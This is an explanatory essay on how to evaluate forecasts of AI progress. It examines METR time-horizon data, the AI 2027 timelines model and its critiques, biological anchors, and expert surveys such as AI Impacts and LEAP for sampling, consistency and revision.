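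The evidence also came from few sources. Costa counted 71 quantitative events, such as benchmark results and field experiments, and METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of them, or 73%. By a standard measure of concentration, this is equivalent to having about 1.85 equally large sources. Costa says this is not a criticism of METR, but 52 results from one set of tasks can share the same errors. The March correction, for example, fixed an error in one line of the calculation that had affected the results for every model.

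The 73% figure depends on how Costa counts. He appears to count each of the 26 systems twice, once for its 50% horizon and once for its 80% horizon, which would explain METR's total of 52 events. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 26 of 45 events, or 58%. It would also mean there is less evidence overall, because METR calculates both horizons from the same attempts.

Costa also checked whether forecasters can combine results from the old and new versions of METR's test. Only seven systems in his record had results on both. Among them, a time horizon twice as long on the old version corresponded to one about 2.3 times as long on the new version, with a plausible range from 2.03 to 2.62. METR's estimate of the growth rate therefore also depends on the version used. For models since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days on the old version and every 131 days on the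 new one.

Costa found six systems with scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The relationship between the two sets of scores depended on the mathematical scale he chose. On one scale, a gain on MMLU corresponded to an almost equal gain on MMLU-Pro, and on another, the gain on MMLU-Pro was twice as large. Six or seven systems are too few to settle such questions. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure from a one-to-one relationship would take roughly 23 to 31 systems with scores on both tests.

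The audit is a preprint by a single author, who selected the 62 systems partly because they suited his planned analysis. He lists four known systems that he left out and says his percentages describe his sample, not the whole field. A different selection, such as one with more results from Epoch AI or government testers, would probably make METR less dominant. His selection is less likely to explain the shortage of systems with both compute estimates and time horizons, because companies seldom disclose how much computation their newest models used. He also used only public evidence, so developers may be able to make forecasts that outsiders can't check.

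### Evidence from real work

Some developers now publish figures on how AI performs in their own research, which gives forecasters a source other than METR. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March and 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

These rates are much lower than a casual reader would expect from METR's results, since Claude Opus 4.6 already had a 12-hour horizon in February. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He is probably right about current ability, and METR itself says its tasks are cleaner than most real work.

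Growth is less clear from the figures. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If the mix of work stayed similar, the length of task they completed at a given success rate at least roughly doubled in seven months. The mix matters a great deal, because October success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing one kind of code. Naam finds much slower growth at an 80% success rate. OpenAI used its own estimates of how long tasks would take people and how often agents succeeded, so this is a separate source, but outsiders can't easily check it.

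### Questions to put to any forecast

If someone predicts that by 2028 AI will complete software projects that take a person a month, a reader can ask four questions about the evidence.

- What did anyone actually observe? A month is about 167 working hours, and the longest task in METR's earlier test took under 30. Before the November update, that test contained no direct evidence about month-long projects, so the forecast depended on extrapolating the trend.
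- Who observed it? An outside tester and the company that sells the model may both be honest, but the company can choose which results to publish. It matters too whether someone else could repeat the test.
- How many independent sources are there? Ten articles and three forecasting models that all use METR's time horizons count as one source. OpenAI's records of its own research would be a second.
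- What is missing, and is it missing at random? Data are missing at random, roughly speaking, if the reason a value is absent has nothing to do with what it would have shown.

It is easy to overlook which models are missing from the data. In Costa's sample, every closed model released in 2026 lacked a compute estimate, so a trend fitted to the seven complete cases leaves out the models that matter most for the next forecast. METR's time horizon data also has gaps, because METR publishes an estimate only when it is confident in it. It attributes the gaps mainly to limited capacity, but models too strong for its tasks are also harder to measure.

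Sometimes the reason evidence is missing is known. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) stated conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but the company had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Evidence withheld for that reason is more likely to concern methods that work well, so outsiders who see only the rest may underestimate the speed-up. This bias isn't certain, since METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. A forecaster who can't see the removed evidence should give a wider range and extend it further towards faster progress than towards slower.

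## Is the forecasting method sound, and was it applied as described?

Even with good data, a forecaster has to choose a way of getting from the data to a date. The simplest is trend extrapolation. If a quantity doubles at regular intervals, the time until it reaches a target is

$$\text{waiting time} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target}}{\text{current value}}\right)$$

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. Going from one hour to eight, for example, takes three.

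### From 16 hours to a working month

METR tested the Mythos preview in March 2026 and estimated its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours would take about 3.4 doublings. In January 2026, METR estimated the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for all models since 2019.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Wait at 89 days | Wait at 196 days |
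|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 382 days | 842 days |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 301 days | 663 days |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 143 days | 314 days |

The central estimates are January 2027 and January 2028, but the full range runs from August 2026 to July 2028. For this target, the starting value changes the wait by a factor of 2.7, slightly more than the doubling time, which changes it by a factor of 2.2. The starting value matters much less for distant targets. If the target were ten working years, it would change the wait by a factor of only 1.3, while the doubling time would still change it by a factor of 2.2.

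The choice of target can matter as much as either. At an 80% success rate, Mythos's horizon was only 3.1 hours. A one-month horizon is 5.8 doublings away, which would take between 512 and 1,127 days if the 80% horizon grows at the same rates. Costa argues that a dated forecast needs a defined target, something to measure progress against, and a rule for deciding when the threshold has been crossed. The forecast "AI will do a month's work by 2027" lacks at least that rule.

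The formula also assumes that the trend continues. Sarma and colleagues note that similar extrapolations worked reasonably well for computer chips, but that the method can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) suggests a rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. By that rule, the trend since 2019 should last several more years, but the faster one since 2024 should last only about two.

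### The AI 2027 timelines model

The scenario AI 2027 was written because its authors knew of no good scenarios that followed events all the way through, according to AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). To support their dates, they published a more elaborate extrapolation, a model of when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. In the scenario, the company has one in March 2027.

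The simpler of the model's two versions has five steps:

1. Start from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months.
2. Extend the horizon along a curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Most of the rest went to steady doubling, and 10% to growth that slows down.
3. Find when the horizon reaches the length that a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic, the other main forecaster, chose 1.5 months, and Lifland chose ten years.
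4. Add some months for the system to become cheap and fast enough.
5. Shorten the wait, because AI will speed up AI research along the way.

A computer repeats these steps many times with inputs drawn at random from the forecasters' ranges, which produces a spread of dates. The other version, which the authors preferred, starts from the date when AI matches the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and adds their estimates of how long it would take to overcome several further obstacles.

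### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected to almost every step. The main target was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ and each later one is shorter by a fraction $\alpha$, then $n$ doublings take

$$T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

The total time for $n$ doublings never exceeds $T_0/\alpha$, however large $n$ becomes. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. When titotal used the formula to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a negative number with an imaginary part.

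The 45 months don't depend on where the horizon starts. A Reddit user reran the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland replies that a doubling time applies to a particular level of ability. An AI system with a much shorter horizon would be earlier on the curve, where doublings take longer, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also raise the doubling time. This is a good answer to the nanosecond example. But it means the estimate of today's doubling time determines most of the result, and the forecasters' 80% range for that estimate ran from 2.5 to 9 months. The horizon becomes infinite after 25 months at the low end of that range and after 90 months at the high end.

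The best argument for such a curve comes from METR's paper on time horizons. An AI system that succeeded at 80% of the tasks human experts can do, however long those tasks took them, would have no limit on task length, so its 80% horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such a system is ever built, growth must become faster than steady doubling at some point. titotal doubts that horizons should go to infinity, since a task that takes a person a thousand years is already enormous.

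Even if METR's argument is right, it doesn't show that the acceleration had begun by 2025 or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last. Lifland guesses that the acceleration becomes substantial somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months, and he says the curve is probably too aggressive for shorter tasks. Still, he now thinks the model should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance.

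The forecasters also stopped citing the shrinking delay between when companies train a model and when they release it as evidence of acceleration. titotal pointed out that this shrinking delay makes progress between releases look faster than it was, which is a reason to expect slower growth.

### Varying the inputs

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how far the answer moves. The threshold in step 3 is a good one to try, because Lifland's was about 80 times Jurkovic's. From 15 minutes, it takes ten doublings to reach 1.5 months and just over 16 to reach ten years. With steady doubling every 4.5 months, that is 45 months against 73. On the superexponential curve it is 29 months against 37, so an enormous disagreement about what a superhuman coder needs changes the date by only eight months. (These figures leave out steps 4 and 5.)

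titotal drew six curves that someone could defend with the data available in 2025, without endorsing any of them, and worked out when each would reach the two thresholds:

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with faster research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the 2024–25 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
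| Gentle acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

On METR's long-run trend, the choice of threshold moves the date by four years. Opinions about the threshold differ more widely than the table suggests. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, has asked whether automating coding requires a horizon of one month or one of 100 years. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, which would take 2.5 years at 89 days per doubling and 5.5 years at 196.

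A sensitivity analysis can miss an important assumption if it tests too narrow a range of values. The second version of the model assumed that RE-Bench scores would level off at 2.0, well above the best human's estimated 1.5. The forecasters tried limits from 1.75 to 2.25 and reported that the forecast hardly changed. But titotal noticed that every limit they tried was above 1.5. With a limit of 1.4, the model would have predicted that AI would never match the best human.

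titotal also fitted the curve without assuming any limit, and found that scores had nearly peaked already. The authors answered that this implied a maximum of 0.5, although known solutions scored 1.0. They were right to reject that fit, because the best AI score had reached 1.13 by the end of 2025.

Varying an input can also hide a fault in the model's structure. *The practical value of flawed models* describes an earlier test of the AI 2027 code that set the chance of superexponential growth close to zero because the curve looked suspicious. This removed the curve from the results, but the tester did not discover how strange it was until titotal's critique. The original model also treated the 10% reduction and the 15-minute starting horizon as exact, so its random draws never varied them. The horizon would become infinite after 56 months with an 8% reduction and after 30 months with a 15%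 reduction. Lifland's next version added uncertainty about the reduction.

### Reading the code

The model's code was public, so titotal could check whether it matched the written description. The description of the second version included a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which gave an 80% range of early 2026 to early 2027 for matching the best human. The code never used that curve and instead used a range that each forecaster had entered himself. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

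titotal at first called this a falsehood, but withdrew the word after finding the ranges in a table in the write-up. Lifland defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement and agreed that the description should have been clearer. The adjustment is reasonable, since a forecaster may know things that a curve doesn't capture. But a reader who thought the date came from benchmark data would have trusted it more than a personal estimate, so on this point the method in the second version was not applied as described.

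A graph that the authors shared widely had a similar problem. Its caption said that each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%, and the curve did not come from the model. After titotal complained, Lifland plotted actual model runs in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, and agreed that the public graph did not represent them well.

Published code doesn't show whether the inputs are sensible. The reason for the 10% reduction, for example, appears nowhere in the program's roughly 300 lines. Code also helps only if someone reads it, and Sarma and colleagues found that independent researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce influential forecasting models or look for errors in them. In this case the reader was a volunteer working in spare time. The code can also change during a review. Before titotal had finished, Lifland had put a new version online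 without announcing it, and it contained equations that the write-up did not yet explain.

### Testing the model against the past

A backtest applies a forecasting method to the data available at an earlier date and compares the result with what happened next. titotal did something similar by running the AI 2027 model backwards from 2025. According to the model, AI research in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made progress only 3% to 30% faster.

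The AI Futures Project traced most of the mismatch between its superexponential curve and past time horizons to a bug in how the code calculated the speed of research between the present and the arrival of a superhuman coder. Fixing the bug made that curve fit much better, but made the steady-doubling curve fit worse. The forecasters admit that they had not checked the fit before publication and that the superexponential curve's good fit was luck.

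Data from 2026 allow a better test, because the authors could not have known them. The model's starting point was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Thirteen months later, METR tested Mythos. These are the 80% horizons that different assumptions give for March 2026, without any effect of AI on research speed:

| Assumption | 80% horizon in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Steady doubling every seven months (METR's long-run rate) | 54 minutes |
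| Steady doubling every 4.5 months | 1 hour 51 minutes |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| METR's measurement of Mythos | 3 hours 6 minutes |

titotal had criticised the authors for using the recent growth rate instead of the long-run one. On this evidence the recent rate was the better choice, though it is a single measurement of one unusually strong model.

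The test provides very little evidence about the shape of the curve. After 13 months, the horizons predicted by the two versions with a 4.5-month doubling time differ by only half an hour, but their dates for reaching a ten-year horizon differ by three years. The assumption that AI would speed up research did badly. With it, titotal's reconstruction of Jurkovic's central forecast reached a horizon of 1.5 months, or about 250 hours, by mid-2026. The best measured 80% horizon that spring was about three hours.

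A deeper weakness of backtests is that very different forecasts can fit the same past data. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points and saw almost no difference in how well they matched. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months. A modeller who already knows the past can also adjust a model until it fits. And no past data can show how research will go once AI does most of it, because that hasn't happened yet.

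For such reasons, the AI Futures Project gives less weight to a good fit with past data than to its conceptual arguments. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely a model should match that data, and concludes that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match. That objection is fair for individual data points, which are noisy, but it is a weaker defense of the research-speed error, where the model contradicted its own author's estimate.

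### How far the corrections moved the date

Fixing the bug that titotal found would have moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. That fix and other corrections, many of them from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median under Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors paid each critic $500. They had initially replied that the critique would not move their median significantly, but Lifland later edited the reply to say that it might.

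Before any new evidence about AI came in, the correction moved the median forecast from 28 months after publication to 55, roughly doubling the expected wait. That is a large change, although the AI Futures Project describes revisions of this size as normal in a young field.

In December 2025, the group replaced the model altogether. With Lifland's central inputs, the old model's superexponential curve reached a superhuman coder in January 2027, and its steady-doubling curve in September 2028. The new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference from the earlier date:

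| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before full automation of coding | about 2 years |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly how time horizons grow | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | about 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of this change came from the finding that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than expected. Nearly all the rest came from changes to the model rather than changes in the world. Readers could not have seen from the original model's random draws how much such changes could move the forecast, because the draws varied the inputs but kept the equations fixed. The new model gave only a 9% chance of a superhuman coder before the old model's median date.

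The new date also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, replacing the superexponential curve with steady doubling delays the forecast date for full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. If the doubling time is then set to four months, the date becomes 2030.

The authors' grading of their scenario gives a more favourable impression, putting progress at 65% and later 75% of the predicted pace. The scenario allowed 23 months from its publication to a superhuman coder. At the slower pace, that milestone would arrive between October 2027 and March 2028. Even the later date is almost four years before the new model's. Both results can be fair because they measure different things. The grading covered the early part of the scenario, when progress was still close to the existing trend. The disputed part, in which AI speeds up its own development,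 comes later. The authors also graded themselves, and an outsider might have weighted the items differently.

### Biological anchors

An earlier generation of forecasting models didn't use benchmarks. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and when someone could afford it. Her median estimate for AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution was about 2050.

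The method's weakness was its main input, the estimate of the brain's computing capacity. Sarma and colleagues report that these estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and that modest changes in the biological assumptions can move the forecast date by decades. A thousandfold error in the required computation is about ten doublings, so if affordable computation doubled every two years, the date would be wrong by about 20 years. Nobody has systematically replicated the model. Analyses that put newer trends into similar models give central dates around 2030.

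The AI Futures Project thinks forecasts based on computing power have a "surprisingly good track record", citing Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s, which is closer to current forecasts than most people's expectations were at the time. But current forecasts may also be wrong, so matching them doesn't show that a prediction was accurate. Only Moravec's date has passed, and he was wrong to predict in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010.

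### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal doesn't object to rough models as an exercise, but does object to people treating them as rigorous research and basing life decisions on them. The critique offers no rival forecast, on the grounds that any precise one would be just as shaky and would make people overconfident. Its advice is to make plans that hold up however AI turns out.

Lifland replies that people can't avoid forecasting AI progress. Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school is relying on a guess about when AI will be able to do legal work, even if they never put a number on it. Advice to plan for extreme uncertainty doesn't help much, because it leaves open whether the chance of AGI next year is 10% or 0.1%. The alternative to a model is intuition, and he would rather use both.

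This is a convincing defence of publishing the model. Because its assumptions were written down, an outsider could find a bug and the authors could calculate that it changed the forecast by nine months. They could later estimate that ignoring experiments' computing needs had changed it by about a year. If they had only said that 2027 felt right, critics could have disagreed but could not have recalculated the forecast.

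This defence does less to justify the confidence the model inspired. In a comment under the critique, one reader distinguished between straightforward extrapolations and functions chosen to match what the forecasters already believed. The second kind reflects the forecasters' judgement, so it counts as evidence only if that judgement is good. Lifland conceded that the write-up didn't make prominent how many of the inputs were personal estimates. He hesitated to add a warning because it might lead some readers to dismiss the forecast entirely, but acknowledged that this reason could be a rationalisation.

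Corrections also help only people who hear about them. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in its first few weeks, but the authors' full reply to titotal came out months later on a blog. Many of those visitors have probably never learned that the median changed.

Lifland allows for errors that nobody has found yet. When his earlier model gave December 2028, he used 2030 as his own median, and by the end of 2025 he thought the later date looked more accurate. His new model gave late 2030 for full automation of coding, a slightly different milestone, and he moved that date to mid-2032, partly for the same reason. He chose the size of that adjustment by intuition, but he published both dates, so readers can see how far his judgment moved the forecast.

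## Can forecasts of distant AI milestones be checked before the date arrives?

Lifland's forecast for the automation of coding will be settled within a decade. Many other AI forecasts concern much later dates, or milestones so loosely defined that people may never agree whether AI has reached them. Nobody can give these forecasts a Brier score yet, but a reader can check whether forecasters change their answers when the wording changes, whether their answers are consistent with each other, whether they revised their dates in response to evidence, and who was asked. Failing these checks is a good reason to trust a forecast less, though passing them doesn't make it right.

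### What experts currently forecast

AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It asks when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The latest results came out in September 2026, and the Hungarian business site Portfolio summarises them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The table compares these results with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel (LEAP) and from Metaculus.

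| Forecasters | Milestone | Collected | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Published AI researchers | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
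| Metaculus forecasters | AI meets four conditions, which include robotic skills | February 2026 | 2033 |

LEAP's date of 2050 is easy to misquote because it comes from a conditional question. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. A second question assumed that this would happen and asked when, and the median answers were a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, which happens around 2057. This date is rough because it combines the medians of separate questions.

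LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost up to five times as much as a human. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's own article instead describes a system that beats "the top human performance" on most such tasks, which is a higher standard.

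Machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people would easily meet LEAP's standard for ability and cost. The AI researchers therefore forecast a harder milestone, but they gave an earlier date. This may be partly because LEAP requires a product to be on sale and most panelists to recognise it as AGI, while AI Impacts asks only what is feasible. The two groups also consist of different people. But the LEAP experts answered 16 months later, after a period of rapid progress, which makes their later date harder to explain.

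80,000 Hours considers the Metaculus definition too strict, because robots lag behind other AI, but also too lax, because a system could meet it without being able to do long projects or make scientific discoveries.

### Every task or every occupation

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The 50% date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. In all four surveys, the date for occupations was more than 50 years later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives the results of the first three surveys, and Portfolio gives those of the fourth.

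| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined people continuing to work in a few jobs, such as the priesthood. Sarma and colleagues write that the question about occupations requires economic deployment as well as ability. However, respondents were told in both questions to think about "feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human. If either explanation is right, many respondents did not follow those instructions.

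Two differences in how the questions were asked could also contribute to the gap. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents forecast dates for four particular jobs and named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap.

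In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. AI Impacts gave many questions only to random subsets of respondents, so perhaps few individuals contradicted themselves. But random groups of this size should have similar opinions, and the 69-year gap between their forecasts is far too large to be due to chance.

The format of the answer also affects the forecast. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the years in which a milestone's probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for its probability by particular years. In 2023, the 50% date for every task was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

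AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting a range instead of a single year. Pooling the answers about tasks and occupations gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range shows the uncertainty much better than "2047" does. But it is a compromise between two answers that can't both be right, so it shouldn't be read as what the typical researcher believes.

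Forecasts can use the same abbreviation, HLMI, for different milestones. It can stand for *high-level* machine intelligence, which requires machines to beat human workers at every task. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers a 2019 survey, uses it for *human-level* machine intelligence, which requires machines to beat only the median worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks.

A reporting mistake can change the meaning of an expert forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average expert's answer was 23%, which an early report presented as the probability of that scenario. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal objected to this. An expert who is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" is also certain that most of the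 panel won't. The institute revised the report because of this error and also corrected its post *Introducing LEAP*.

### Other answers that should fit together

Machines that could do every task could also do AI research, so AI research should be at least as likely to be automated by any given date. According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent in 2023 gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033 and a 10% chance by 2043. The combined forecast for every task, which averaged everyone's probabilities, was 25% by the early 2030s and 50% by 2047. Part of this conflict comes from comparing a median with an average, which a few very confident people can raise, but it is still hard to see how one job could be so much less likely than all the tasks together.

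The 2016 survey had similar problems. Alexander notes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that respondents gave 2020 as the year when AI would have a 50% chance of sorting images of unfamiliar objects into classes, but when asked for the probability in 2026, they also said 50%.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used a design that allows a more exact check. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked people how likely each scenario was. They then asked for forecasts of the economy within each scenario and for an overall forecast. If the forecasts are averages, the overall one has to satisfy

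$$E[G] = \sum_s P(s)\,E[G \mid s]$$

where $G$ is economic growth, $P(s)$ is the probability of scenario $s$, and $E[G \mid s]$ is the growth expected in that scenario. In an invented example, an economist gives the three scenarios probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and expects growth of 2%, 2.5% and 3.5% in them. Her overall forecast should be 2.5%. If she says 2%, she has ignored her own probabilities for faster progress. The formula doesn't hold exactly for medians, so a small mismatch between median forecasts isn't necessarily a mistake.

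None of these checks shows which of two conflicting answers is wrong. The 2023 respondents could have been right about tasks and wrong about occupations, or the reverse.

### Did the dates move with the evidence?

Good forecasters change their dates when they learn something new, but they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change. Someone who expects to give an earlier date next year already has a reason to give it now. If nothing surprising happens, the median date should move slightly later each year, because the milestone has not arrived.

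The date by which AI researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. If earlier and later revisions were equally likely, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time, so this pattern alone proves little. ChatGPT came out between the second and third surveys and may have justified a large revision. The small change over the previous six years is more surprising, because GPT-3 came out during that period.

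AI Impacts also asked when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, such as writing a high-school essay. These offer a better test. Alexander graded the forecasts, though he admits that when AI reached a milestone is often a matter of opinion. By his count, the 2016 respondents' dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. The 2022 respondents did far worse, although they had six more years of evidence. AI reached nine milestones earlier than they expected and none later. For eight of the nine, they had given less than a 10% chance of AI reaching the milestone so soon.

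Some of the nine had happened before the survey. A poker program beat champions in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this to happen in 2027. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI had already done. That assumption can't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey. Respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

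Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable rather than a date. In 2016, AI that could write essays sounded about seven years away, which turned out to be right, but something that sounded a few years away in 2022 might have been only months away. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. That is halfway between the zero years expected if respondents had kept to their dates and the six expected if they had given the same number of years each time.

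Forecasts on Metaculus moved more sharply. For a fairly easy version of general AI, the median fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, rose by about 15 years, then fell again in April 2022. Many commenters attributed the second fall to Google's PaLM model, which mainly confirmed a trend researchers already knew about. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly changed the forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo's explanation is that big events prompt people to rethink the whole question, so a forecast can move when an event happens without the event being the reason. In the year to February 2026, the median for the harder question in the table above moved two years further into the future.

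When different people answer each survey, a change in the forecast date may only reflect a change in who answered. LEAP avoids this by asking the same people again. In 2025 and 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These forecasts are much steadier than those on Metaculus, but their steadiness doesn't show that a small change was the right response to nine months of progress.

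### Who answered, and who did not

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016, 21% responded, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The rate fell to 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Low rates are normal for surveys this large, but the results could still be heavily biased. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Since only one in ten of those invited answered, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from about 5% to 95%.

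The real uncertainty is probably much smaller. AI Impacts paid participants and revealed little about the survey's subject in the invitation. In 2023, most groups responded at similar rates, and only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. This counts against the idea that the survey mainly attracted people who wanted to promote a cause, but it also means that most answers came from people who had not thought extensively about the question.

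One participant, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said the extinction questions were vague about how extinction would happen and what the AI could do. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered extinction a concern. That justifies asking the question, but the vagueness van Erven described is a good reason not to treat the answers as precise probabilities.

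The 2024 survey probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses. Like the heads of those companies, these researchers know the newest systems but stand to gain from high expectations of AI. Including more of them would probably have made the forecast dates earlier, but not necessarily more accurate.

Academics have less to gain from forecasting an early date, but they also risk little by being wrong. Alexander cites "Platt's law", a half-serious observation that people always expect transformative AI in about 30 years. The forecaster will probably have retired by then, so nobody is likely to hold a wrong forecast against them.

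Choosing a different group of experts may change the forecast less than one would expect. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public, and found more disagreement within these groups than between them.

### Do accurate short-term forecasters agree about the long term?

If accurate short-term forecasters shared a view of the distant future, that would be a reason to take that view seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this by comparing the accuracy of participants in its 2022 tournament on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of several risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most and least accurate quarters of participants differed little in how worried they were.

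According to Grace and colleagues, the median AI expert in the tournament put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing good arguments, did not change either group's views much.

Accurate short-term forecasters did not favour either side, so the result gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% because of their records, or the experts' 3% because they forecast AI benchmarks more accurately. Short-term skill may still be useful over longer periods, since nobody yet knows whose long-term forecasts were more accurate.

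The tournament is also a fairly weak test. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* says that separating consistent skill from luck takes about 100 questions, and only 38 were available. Random error in the accuracy scores would make any real correlation look smaller. With 169 participants, a correlation would have to be about 0.15 to reach statistical significance, so a weak one could easily have gone undetected.

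More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, although only five domain experts answered. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, as both groups expected, the result will provide almost no evidence about which group was right, because the superforecasters' probability for it (99%) was only 1.09 times the experts' (91%).

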